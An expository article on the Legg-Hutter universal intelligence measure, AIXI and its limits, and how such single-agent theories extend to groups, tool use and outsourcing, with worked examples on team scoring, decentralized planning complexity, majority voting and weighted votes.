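# Extending formal theories of individual intelligence to groups, tools and outsourcing

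## What single-agent theories say, and three ways to extend them

A formal theory of intelligence is a mathematical account of what makes one system better than another at reaching goals. Most of these theories describe a single agent, one system that receives observations and chooses actions. But people often solve problems with the help of other people or tools. A research group can find a proof that none of its members would have found alone, a surveyor works with instruments, and most people in a legal dispute hand it to a lawyer. Researchers have therefore tried to extend the theories to groups, to agents with tools, and to agents that pass their problems to someone else.

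The usual starting point is universal intelligence, a measure that Legg and Hutter (2007) define in *Universal Intelligence*. They first summarize psychologists' informal definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then try to make each part of that summary mathematically exact.

### The agent and its environment

The agent and the environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The history is the record of everything they have sent each other, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action (or the probability of each possible action) for every history it could meet. The theory treats the policy as the agent, regardless of what produces the actions, so Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be a human pushing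 buttons on a keyboard.

Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, 0, 1 or 2, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the policy "always guess 1" earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin instead lands heads with probability p, guessing 2 earns p² dollars on average and guessing 1 earns 2p(1 − p), so 2 becomes the better guess once p passes two thirds. A sensible agent starts by guessing 1, keeps count of the results, and switches if the coins look biased.

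The agent can learn its goal from the reward, so nobody has to explain it. People train animals the same way. Legg and Hutter chose this approach because a definition meant to cover dogs and machines can't assume that the agent understands instructions.

One number then scores a policy π in an environment μ, namely the total reward it can expect there, written V. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. That keeps the sums finite and spares them the choice of a discount rate, a factor that makes distant rewards count for less. (Later work on the theory mostly discounts anyway.)

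The setup sharply separates the agent from the world. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) calls this the dualistic model: the agent influences the environment only through its actions, and the environment influences the agent only through observations and rewards. He says the model is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go but often false for agents in the real world, which are part of the environment they act on. The boundary is also less obvious for a person with a notebook than for a lone chess program, because the notebook could be counted as part of the agent or part of the environment.

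### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to be every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter follow Occam's razor by giving simpler ones more weight. For example, the expected continuation of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, and its next value is 58. Both rules fit the data, but 58 is a wrong answer on every intelligence test. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simpler rule.

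The yardstick for simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on some fixed reference machine, which one can think of as a choice of programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, since a short loop prints it. A typical string of a trillion coin tosses has a K of about a trillion, because no program does much better than to spell the string out. Programs can describe environments as well as strings, so each environment μ has a complexity K(μ) too. Every extra bit halves its weight:

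$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here E is the set of admissible environments and Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the policy π. Υ(π) is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight.

K measures an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An extremely complex environment can still be very easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

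Legg and Hutter use the formula to compare simple learning programs with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In an invented example, the learner tracks which rewards followed its recent actions and picks the action with the best record, except that one time in ten it acts at random. Deep Blue only plays chess, so its presses in the two button games are effectively arbitrary.

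| Environment | K (invented) | Weight | Learner's reward | Deep Blue's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons pays, always the same one | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A button pays if it differs from the last one pressed | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chess against a fixed opponent | 8 | 1/256 | 0 | 0.9 |

The learner scores 0.225 + 0.1125 + 0, or about 0.338. Deep Blue scores 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.0035, or about 0.191. Its mastery of chess adds only 0.0035 to its total, and would add a negligible amount with a realistic K for the rules of chess. Legg and Hutter think a narrow machine should score low.

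The chess row also includes a second player, the opponent, which a theory of one agent has to treat as part of the environment. A perfect opponent takes few bits to describe, because exhaustive search is a short program and K doesn't depend on how long a program runs.

### AIXI and two limits

AIXI, which Hutter devised before the measure existed, is the policy with the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each the prior weight 2 to the minus K. As it receives observations, it reduces the weight of hypotheses that predicted them badly. Before each action, it considers all possible futures, weights them by their probability under the updated hypotheses, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI is a theoretical ideal rather than a practical design. It scores highest by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived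 the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations.

Nobody can run it. No program computes K for every input, which puts both the measure and AIXI out of reach. For AIXI the situation is worse than that. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that it isn't even limit computable: no program settles on AIXI's choices in the end, even with unlimited time to revise its guesses. (They did construct a version of AIXI that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward and that a program can approach in this way.)

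Legg and Hutter knew that their measure was incomputable and defended it by analogy with randomness, whose mathematical definition is also incomputable. In practice, people test a sequence for many regularities and accept that they may have missed some deeper pattern. If randomness meant passing those tests, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them. On this view, it is better to keep the clean definition and improve the tests.

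Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, then built such a test. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and treated each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often in a random draw, so the draw itself provides the weighting. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, and they flipped the sign of the rewards at random so that an agent acting blindly would score zero. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as their designs would suggest, from random action through progressively better learning algorithms to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter episodes. So one can estimate something close to the measure, at least when the programs and environments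 are small.

The other limit, which is harder to remove, is that K depends on the reference machine. By a standard theorem, changing the machine alters K by at most a constant that is the same for every object. This doesn't settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it did, because a constant number of bits in K is a constant factor in the weights, and that factor can be large. Suppose the machine in the three-environment example has chess built in as a basic instruction. Chess then has a complexity of 1 bit, the fixed button 4 bits and the alternating button 5 bits. The learner's score drops to about 0.084 and Deep Blue's rises to about 0.497, which reverses their ranking even though no complexity changed by more than seven bits.

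*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy, however bad, unless the policy's expected future reward falls almost to zero. The proof constructs an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture of hypotheses as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the first departure from it. The reference machine is chosen to give this environment a large share of the prior weight. While AIXI follows the policy, the constructed environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so AIXI never sees evidence against that environment and has reason to keep following the policy. In one example, the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and earns a third of the available reward. AIXI with the matching prior does the same,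 which is worse than guessing each bit by coin flip.

From this construction they derive that AIXI, built on one machine and scored on another, can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence. They get a similar result by keeping AIXI fixed and changing the scoring, so that nearly all the weight falls on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They also show that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

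Nobody has a definition of a "reasonable" machine that would let us dismiss these as perverse. Legg and Hutter's expectation in 2007 was roughly that any reasonable choice would do, at least for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Requiring the machine to simulate an ordinary one with only a few extra bits doesn't exclude the machine behind the obedient AIXI, whose overhead is at most seven bits when the threshold for disobedience is a hundredth of the maximum reward. The rule also needs an ordinary machine to compare against, which brings back the original choice. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to pick out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

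The problem looks less serious in practice. When Legg and Veness varied details of their machine, such as the number of symbols and the order of the outputs, the results barely changed. But they note that this is one data point, and small changes to one tiny language are a mild test compared with what Leike and Hutter proved possible.

### One chess player, three questions

Take a club chess player called Vera. Someone who wants to know how good she is could mean several things.

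They could mean how well she does among other players, which is social intelligence. The agent is still Vera alone and the reward is still hers, but the environment now contains other agents, who have their own policies and may have studied her games. A style that wins in one club can lose in another, so her score depends on whom she plays. In principle, the formula for universal intelligence already covers this case, since a computable opponent is part of a computable environment. But opponents count only to the extent that short programs happen to contain them. As Leike points out, none of the environments AIXI considers contains another AIXI, because AIXI assumes that its environment is computable and isn't computable itself.

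They could also mean how well her team does, which is collective intelligence. Suppose Vera and two clubmates consult over every move and play as one side. We now score their joint policy, meaning the policies of all three taken together, and the reward goes to the team. Say the three score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 alone and 0.65 together. Their group advantage, the team's score minus a stated baseline, is 0.15 over the average member and 0.05 over the best one. But if the best one would have scored 0.7 with three times as long on the clock, the team's advantage over a single agent with the same total thinking time is minus 0.05. Because the baseline can change whether the team comes out ahead, a claim that groups are cleverer than individuals means very little without one.

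Legg and Hutter would probably reject the comparison by thinking time, because their definition of intelligence excludes resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human because its brain is smaller. That seems right in the rat's case, but excluding resources is awkward for a theory of groups, where adding a member nearly always adds resources and the interesting question is what else the member adds.

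Or they could mean how well Vera does with a chess program, or with an analyst she has hired. We can then draw the line between agent and environment in two places without changing the games themselves. If the program counts as part of the environment, consulting it is an action. Vera enters a position and receives an evaluation as an observation, and the score measures her skill at using the program. If it counts as part of the agent, the agent is Vera plus the program, which may play far better than she does alone.

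The analyst raises this problem and a few more. He has his own policy and may have his own aims, for example if he charges by the hour, and she has to decide whether to trust an answer she couldn't have found herself. She is outsourcing, which means handing part of a problem to another solver and using the answer. In his Theory of Intelligences, the biologist Michael Hochberg classes both tools and helpers as "proxies", supports that were not part of a system at its start. Researchers in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats action as a way of keeping observations close to expectations, hope to describe single agents and groups in the same terms.

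The answers can differ. Vera might be very strong in tournaments but useless in consultation because she won't explain her moves. A weaker clubmate who knows when to distrust the engine might beat her when engines are allowed.

### Four tests for a general theory

Any theory that claims to cover all these cases should put every system on one scale, avoid relying on hand-picked tasks, explain where ability comes from, and give a quantity that people can estimate in practice. Legg and Hutter's list of desirable properties for comparing definitions of intelligence has counterparts to all of these requirements except explaining where ability comes from.

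Universal intelligence does well at providing a common scale, because a policy's score is a single number that doesn't depend on who else took the test, unlike an IQ, which only places a person within a population. It avoids hand-picked tasks less well than it first appears to. Although nobody selects the environments, someone has to choose the reference machine that determines their weights, and Leike and Hutter's results show that this choice can bias the score as much as a biased selection of tasks would. An extension to teams or tool users that keeps the same weighting has the same problem.

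The measure doesn't explain where ability comes from, and isn't meant to. An agent that succeeds by looking up answers in an absurdly large table still counts as intelligent. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in a table, because discounting makes the later moves nearly worthless. That omission may be acceptable for a single agent, but with a team, people mostly want to know whether the result came from the strongest member, the way the members communicate, or the number of members.

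The sampling test can estimate the score of small learning programs in practice, but estimating a person's score is harder. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a human would score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because the brain is so specialised for human senses, and said it was hard to know without experiments.

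## Treating a group as one agent

Legg and Hutter's formula can score a team without modification, because they place no limits on an agent's internal workings. When Vera and her two clubmates consult over a board, they receive positions and send back moves, and an outsider can't tell whether one person or three chose the move. The simplest extension is therefore to treat the whole group as one agent and put its joint policy into the formula for Υ.

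A consultation team sees one board and makes one move, but in many groups each member has its own observations and actions. Two robots pushing a box, for example, have separate sensors and motors. We can treat such a group as one agent by combining its members' observations and actions. If one robot observes o₁ and the other o₂, the group observes the pair (o₁, o₂), and its action is also a pair. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) uses this method in a proof. It fixes every member's policy, then treats the team as a single agent whose observations and actions are lists with one entry per member. The combined agent needs a single reward, so the method doesn't apply directly to a group whose members have conflicting goals.

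Treating a group as one agent puts a committee, a rat and a chess program on one scale without any new theory, and AIXI remains the upper bound for all of them. However, three people with two buttons each have eight joint actions, while one person with two buttons has two, so comparing them requires translating one set of actions into the other. The choice of translation can change how complex an environment is, which is similar to the reference-machine problem but less serious.

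Treating a group as one agent leaves out who its members are, how they communicate and what the group costs. Three people and three hundred people with the same joint policy get the same Υ score because, as with the giant look-up table, the score doesn't depend on how the actions are produced.

### Why the best single agent is never worse than the best group

Putting a group and an individual on the same scale has an immediate consequence, which takes four steps to derive.

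1. Every group has a policy. Given the record of all observations and actions so far, the members' rules and their conversations determine how probable each next joint action is.
2. Every policy counts as an agent. Legg and Hutter allow any function from histories to action probabilities, including functions that no computer could calculate.
3. Only the policy affects the score. An agent's expected reward is a sum over possible histories, each multiplied by its probability. Two systems with the same policy make every history equally probable, so they earn the same in every environment and have the same Υ.
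4. The best single agent scores at least as high as any particular single agent, including the one that copies the best group.

So no group can outscore the best single agent with the same inputs and outputs. The argument is nearly trivial and hard to reject if one accepts the definition.

The step most open to doubt is the claim that every group has a policy. A group still has one if its members toss a coin before the game to choose a leader. The result affects every later move and isn't in the history, but each action still has a probability given the history alone, and those probabilities form a policy. Information from outside is a bigger problem. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that checks the computer's clock and plays one way in the morning and another in the afternoon. This program has no counterpart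 in the formal theory, which contains no clock. A committee whose members read the newspaper between meetings also has no policy in this sense unless we count the newspaper among its observations. The single agent in the argument must therefore receive everything that any member sees.

The single agent also has to do all the members' thinking. One program can imitate a thousand others by running each in turn, but on one processor this takes about a thousand times as long as running them all at once on a thousand processors of the same speed. This doesn't affect the argument, which allows the single agent unlimited computation. A group can therefore have an advantage over the best single agent only if that agent is bounded, meaning it has too little computation, memory or time, or can't observe enough. Vera is bounded, so her team can still beat her.

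Universal intelligence doesn't include such bounds because it leaves resources out. Besides the case of the clever rat, Legg and Hutter argue that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, they already constrain every real agent, so the definition needn't mention them.

This is a good defence of the score, because a real team's result already reflects its limits. But the formula can't supply the baseline of a single agent with the same total resources. The computable substitutes for K that Legg and Hutter suggest don't help. One of them, Levin's Kt complexity, takes account of a program's running time as well as its length, but it would apply only to the environments, so the agent's own computation would still not be counted.

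### Choosing a leader by lot

Alexander, Du, Hutter and colleagues worked out exactly how one very simple kind of group behaves. They took the idea from sortition, the ancient Athenian practice of choosing officials by lottery. At the start, the group draws one member at random, choosing member i with probability wᵢ, and then acts as that member would for the rest of the interaction.

A programmer could implement this with a random number generator and a line of memory. The agents of the theory have neither, since they are just functions of the history, so Alexander and colleagues had to find a function that behaves in the same way:

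$$(w\cdot\pi)(y\mid h)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,P^{\pi_i}(hy)}{\sum_i w_i\,P^{\pi_i}(h)}$$

The left side is the probability that the group takes action y after history h. On the right, P with the superscript πᵢ is the probability that member i would have chosen all the actions in the history, given the observations in it. The group's probability of taking y is the one an onlooker would assign if they knew that one member was in charge but not which. The onlooker starts with probability wᵢ that member i is in charge and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action.

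Suppose Lena always presses the left button, Raj always presses the right one, and the two have equal weights. The group's first press is equally likely to be left or right. If it is left, Raj can't be in charge, so his weight drops to zero and the group presses left forever.

The main theorem is that the group's intelligence is exactly the weighted average of its members':

$$\Upsilon(w\cdot\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\Upsilon(\pi_i)$$

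The proof shows that each history's probability under the lottery is the weighted average of its probabilities under the members. Expected reward is a weighted sum over histories and Υ is a weighted sum over environments, so the lottery's Υ is the same weighted average of the members' Υ. The proof works for any nonnegative environment weights, so the theorem holds for every reference machine, unlike most results about universal intelligence.

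Alexander and colleagues present this as a way to combine agents without unexpected side effects, because the members' weaknesses can't compound. But the members' strengths can't compound either. The group advantage is exactly zero over the weighted average member and zero or negative over the best member.

A related theorem is that any agent scoring strictly higher than every agent close to it must be deterministic in every situation it can reach. This is because a randomizing agent is the average of two slightly different agents, so it can't score higher than both.

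All this depends on the group drawing only once. Suppose Lena and Raj's group instead draws before every press, and only presses after the first are scored. In a game that rewards repeating the last button, Lena alone, Raj alone and the group that draws once all score 1, but the group that redraws scores 0.5 because it changes buttons half the time. In a game that rewards changing buttons, the first three score 0 and the group that redraws scores 0.5. So just interleaving two members' actions can make a group better or worse than both of them.

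### Sending the right member

A group can also do better by choosing its leader well. Suppose two environments have equal weight, and agent A scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while agent B scores 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Each agent has an intelligence of 0.5. If the group chooses its leader by a lottery with equal chances, it scores 0.5 in both environments and therefore 0.5 overall. It scores 1 if A always leads in the first environment and B in the second, and 0 if these roles are reversed. The members are equally able in all three cases, so the scores differ only because of how well the group matches members to environments. This matching problem is also central to Halmes's measure of collective intelligence.

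Like a single agent, the group needs some clue about which environment it is in. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) had already defined a team that gets its clue from the first observation, encoded as a number. If the number is even, the team acts as A throughout, and if it is odd, as B. This works perfectly if one environment begins with an even number and the other with an odd one. If both begin with an even number, the team acts as A in both and scores 0.5. A cleverer group would have to experiment, which may reduce its reward.

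Alexander noticed that better members can make a worse team under this rule. He described the effect in words, and the table below illustrates it with invented numbers. The even environment begins with an even observation, the odd one with an odd observation, and both have equal weight.

| | Even environment | Odd environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, old version | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| B, old version | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
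| Team of old versions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A, new version | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B, new version | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Team of new versions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both members have doubled their intelligence, but the team has become worse and now scores below either member alone. Each member improved only in environments where the rule sends the other member. Swapping the roles would raise the new team's score to 0.9. The members' intelligence scores are therefore not enough to calculate the team's intelligence. One also needs to know in which environments each member does well and how the team chooses between them.

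The paradox disappears under Alexander's own method of comparing agents, which considers only which of two agents earned more in each environment, not how much more. The method uses a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, which selects exactly one of every set of environments and its complement. One agent ranks above another if the ultrafilter selects the set of environments where it earned more. If A and B each rank above their older versions by this method, the new team ranks above the old one.

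The drawback is that a team of this kind always ties with one of its members. It acts as A in some environments and as B in the rest. One of those two sets must be the winning one, and on that set the team behaves exactly like the member it follows. The team can therefore never beat its best member, even when A and B complement each other perfectly. Alexander calls his own comparators "rather monolithic". For studying groups, it seems better to keep the size of rewards and accept the paradox.

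### What the boundary hides

In the examples so far, one member acted at a time and saw everything. Now suppose two members each see one random bit, and the first must output the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Without a message from the second member, the first member can follow four deterministic rules: always say 0, always say 1, repeat its own bit, or reverse it. Each rule scores 0.5 on average, because the second member's bit is equally likely to make any answer right or wrong. Choosing between the rules at random doesn't help. If the second member sends its bit, the first member can work out the answer and the pair scores 1.

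Treated as one agent, the pair observes both bits, so "output the exclusive-or" is an ordinary policy that scores 1 and needs no message. Sixteen deterministic rules turn two bits into one answer, but without a message the first member can follow only the four that ignore the second bit. To describe separate members correctly, the theory must also require that the group's policy split into local policies, each using only what one member has observed. Bernstein and colleagues define a joint policy this way, but universal intelligence has no such condition. The example also shows that the simulation argument can't be reversed, since a divided group can't always copy a single agent even though a single agent can copy any group.

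Sending a message can also reduce the pair's payoff. If it reduces the payoff by c, the pair earns 1 − c with the message and 0.5 without it, so it should communicate only when c is below one half. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in an earlier conference version of the 2002 paper that appeared online later, give the example of two robots that lose time for pushing a box whenever they stop to communicate. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) also count the bandwidth used, the risk of revealing something to a competitor, and the work of computing the message. They show that when members can message each other directly, exchanging their raw observations is enough for the best possible control. Sometimes members don't need messages at all. For example, if a location has room for only one robot, a robot standing there can infer that its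 partner is somewhere else.

Υ can reflect the burden of communication only if messages pass through the environment, which can lower the reward when they are sent. Messages that stay inside the boundary carry no penalty.

### Planning for one agent and for several

Computer scientists have measured how much the boundary matters when planning a group's behaviour. The planner gets a complete description of a task, including its possible states, the effects of each action, what each agent will observe and the rewards. The number of steps is finite and smaller than the number of states. The planner must decide whether any policy earns at least a given expected reward. All the agents share that reward and can agree on everything in advance, so the difficulty doesn't come from disagreement or ignorance of the rules.

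| Who acts | What they observe | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The whole state | P-complete |
| One agent | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more separate agents | The whole state, if they pooled their observations | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more separate agents | Possibly only part of the state, even if they pooled | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. NEXP contains the problems where a computer can check a guessed solution in exponential time, though finding the solution may take far longer. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the single-agent results in 1987, and Bernstein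 and colleagues proved the results for separate agents.

Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no algorithm can solve the problems for separate agents in polynomial time in every case. Most also expect PSPACE and NEXP to be different, but nobody has proved it, so it remains unproved that the problems are harder for two agents with partial views than for one.

The comparison between the first and third rows is firmer. If the agents' observations together reveal the whole state, treating the group as one agent that sees everything gives a problem in P. With separate agents, the same task is NEXP-complete, so treating the group as one agent provably makes the problem easier. The conference version proved this for three or more agents, and the 2002 paper extended the result to two.

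The conference proof shows the source of the difficulty most clearly. The environment picks two squares on a huge board at random and tells each agent about one of them. Each agent then names a type of tile for its square. The pair avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one correct tiling. The tiles must be the same if the squares are the same and must match if the squares are neighbours, and the corner must have a prescribed tile. A single agent that knew both squares would only have to find two compatible tiles. Separate agents don't know each other's squares, so to be sure of avoiding the penalty they need to agree beforehand on a tiling of the entire board.

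The description of the task stays short even when the board is large, because the environment reveals the positions one bit at a time. On a board of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, it needs only 40 steps to specify two positions, but the agents must agree on more than a million tiles. Deciding whether they can avoid the penalty is equivalent to deciding whether a correct tiling exists, which computer scientists already knew to be NEXP-complete. Bernstein and colleagues took this as evidence that decentralized problems aren't just single-agent problems "in disguise".

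The contrast holds only for a finite horizon. With no limit on the number of steps, the planning problem is undecidable even for one agent with a partial view, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, and adding agents can't make it easier.

Free communication also removes the contrast. If all members share every observation at every step, each can follow the plan for the whole group, and the problem is again one of planning for a single agent. Planning is much harder when they share less often. In one algorithm for groups that share information every k steps, the number of states grows doubly exponentially in k. Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication, which can carry a penalty in their model, didn't reduce the worst-case difficulty of any class of problems they examined.

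Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that even approximating the best joint policy remains in the NEXP range in general. Planning is much easier for some kinds of group. The planner can solve a separate single-agent problem for each robot if each robot's movements and observations are independent of the others', the robots' observations together determine the state, and the group's reward is the sum of their individual rewards. Goldman and Zilberstein also give polynomial-time algorithms for certain tasks in which independent agents work towards a common goal state.

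## When a group should outperform its members

The best single agent can copy any group, so a group can outperform only bounded agents. Since every real agent is bounded, the practical question is which agents a group can outperform and by how much.

### Three baselines

Vera's team outperformed its average member and its best member, but did not outperform a single player with the same total thinking time. Carletti, Guarino and colleagues (2020), in *Problem Solving*, use the average member as the baseline, defining collective intelligence as the group's success rate minus the average success rate of its members. The best member is a stricter baseline, since anyone who knows who that is could ask them instead of the group. Comparing the group with one agent that has equal resources removes any advantage that comes only from having more time or processors.

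*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013), a master's thesis, simulated seven agents answering questions with two possible answers. Alone, the agents were right between 50.0% and 69.3% of the time, averaging 58.4%. As a group, they were right 68.1% of the time by simple majority vote and 73.1% when the better members' votes counted for more.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Advantage of majority vote | Advantage of weighted vote |
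|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 58.4% | +9.7 points | +14.7 points |
| Best member | 69.3% | −1.2 points | +3.8 points |
| Best member with seven independent tries | 86.5% | −18.4 points | −13.4 points |

Halmes didn't calculate the last row, but it follows from his figures. It gives the best member the working time of all seven, so that member can answer each question seven times and choose the most common answer. The 86.5% assumes that the member's mistakes on each attempt are independent of those on the others. If the best member makes the same mistake every time, the extra attempts don't help, the baseline stays at 69.3%, and the weighted vote beats it. So whether this group beats one agent with equal resources depends on how much that agent gains from trying again.

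### Why a majority can beat its members

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of members vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever more than half the members are, so its accuracy is the total probability of those cases:

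$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

With three members and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, which makes 0.648.

To see what happens as the group grows, add two members to a group of 2m − 1. They can change the result only if it depended on a single vote. They turn a wrong result into a right one if both of them are right, and a right result into a wrong one if both are wrong. Subtracting the probability of the harmful case from that of the helpful one gives

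$$P_{2m+1}-P_{2m-1}=\binom{2m-1}{m}\,\bigl(p(1-p)\bigr)^m\,(2p-1)$$

The sign depends only on 2p − 1, so every added pair of voters raises the majority's accuracy if p is above one half and lowers it if p is below. In a very large group, the share of correct votes is almost certain to be close to p, because its variance, p(1 − p)/n, shrinks as n grows. The majority's accuracy therefore approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if it is below.

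| Members | Majority accuracy if p = 0.6 | Majority accuracy if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 11 | about 0.75 | about 0.25 |
| 101 | about 0.98 | about 0.02 |

Halmes noticed that a group with an even number of members gains nothing from the last one. If a coin decides ties, two members, each with accuracy p, are right with probability p² + p(1 − p), which equals p. He proved the same for every even number, so four members do exactly as well as three.

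### When members share their mistakes

Condorcet's theorem assumes that members err independently, but real members often read the same newspaper or copy one another. Suppose three members each answer ten questions and get six right. If exactly two members are right on each of nine questions, and none on the tenth, the majority is right on nine. If all three are right on the same four questions and only one is right on each of the other six, the majority is right on four. So three members with an accuracy of 0.6 can have a majority accuracy anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, depending on how their errors overlap, and it is 0.648 when their errors are independent.

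Shared sources usually lower a group's accuracy, and adding members doesn't fix this. Suppose that on half of all questions every member repeats the same newspaper, which is right 60% of the time, and on the other half they judge independently with the same accuracy. A majority vote of eleven members is then right about 68% of the time, compared with 75% if they always judged independently, and no number of members can raise it above 80%.

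Halmes tested imitation by letting his seven agents answer in turn. Each agent followed partly its own judgement and partly the average of the earlier answers. When the order was random, the majority's accuracy fell as imitation increased, from 68.1% to 58.4%, which is the accuracy of a member picked at random. When the best member answered first, full imitation raised the majority's accuracy slightly, to 69.3%, because everyone repeated that member's answer. This helped only because several members were barely better than chance. In a group of more similar members, copying the better ones lowered accuracy.

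When a group averages its members' numerical estimates, the squared error of the result equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. The more similar the members' errors are, the less the group gains from averaging. Suppose an ox weighs 500 kilograms and two people guess 490 and 520. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250, and the variance of their guesses is 225. The group's estimate of 505 therefore has a squared error of 25, lower than either member's. If they guess 500 and 520 instead, the group's squared error is 100, which is lower than the members' average of 200 but higher than the better member's 0.

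Hong and Page call this result the diversity prediction theorem. By this measure, the group can never do worse than the average member, even if the errors are strongly correlated. But Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that making the guesses more diverse doesn't by itself improve an estimate. More diverse guesses also tend to raise the members' average error, and the formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

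### Weak members, strong members and the weight of a vote

Halmes wanted to study groups without committing himself to any particular task. He borrowed item response functions from psychometrics, the study of mental testing, where they give the probability that a person of a certain ability answers a test item correctly. His version for an agent of ability α and a problem of difficulty λ is

$$P_\lambda(\alpha)=\frac12+\frac{1}{1+\exp(2\lambda/\alpha)}$$

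An agent always solves a problem of zero difficulty, and its accuracy falls towards one half, the rate of a coin toss, as difficulty increases. The seven agents above have abilities from 1 to 7 and face a problem of difficulty 5. Halmes admits that this accuracy function is an arbitrary choice among infinitely many, so his percentages show how voting behaves under these assumptions, not how well any real group would do.

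He compared a simple majority with votes weighted by ability α and with votes weighted by log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the member's accuracy. The logarithmic weights are best when errors are independent, because each vote then multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by P/(1 − P), and adding the logarithms of these odds is the same as multiplying the odds. A member at 50% gets no weight. A member below 50% gets a negative weight, which reverses their vote, so a group whose members are usually wrong could still do very well if it knew how accurate each of them was.

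Halmes started with one good member, right 76.9% of the time, and added weak ones who were right 51.8% of the time. Under simple majority, his formula gives an accuracy of 64.3% with one weak member and 65.2% with two. The weak members are barely better than chance, but they can outvote the good one. Weighting by ability reduced the loss in accuracy, and the logarithmic weights eliminated it. With those weights, about seventeen weak members would have to agree to overrule the good one. When the added members were right 57.6% of the time instead, having more of them helped under all three systems.

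As strong members joined a single weak one, accuracy rose towards 100% whatever the weights. The weights only helped by stopping the weak member from interfering.

To use these weights, the group must know how accurate each member is. Halmes had his agents estimate this from their recent results, and the seven-member group's accuracy dropped only from 73.1% to 72.8%. A group that gets quick, clear feedback can therefore learn whom to trust. The simulation doesn't cover the many real groups that find out only years later, or never, whether a decision was right.

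### Dividing the work

Groups also gain by giving different problems to different members. In Halmes's simulations, a group faces several problems at once, each agent works on one of them, and the agents on the same problem vote. A problem that no agent works on scores zero.

Suppose two specialists face two problems, and each is right 80.3% of the time on their own problem and 57.6% on the other. If each works on their own problem, the group scores 80.3%. If they choose at random, half the time they choose the same problem and leave the other untouched, and a quarter of the time each takes the other's problem. Their average score is then about 51.7%.

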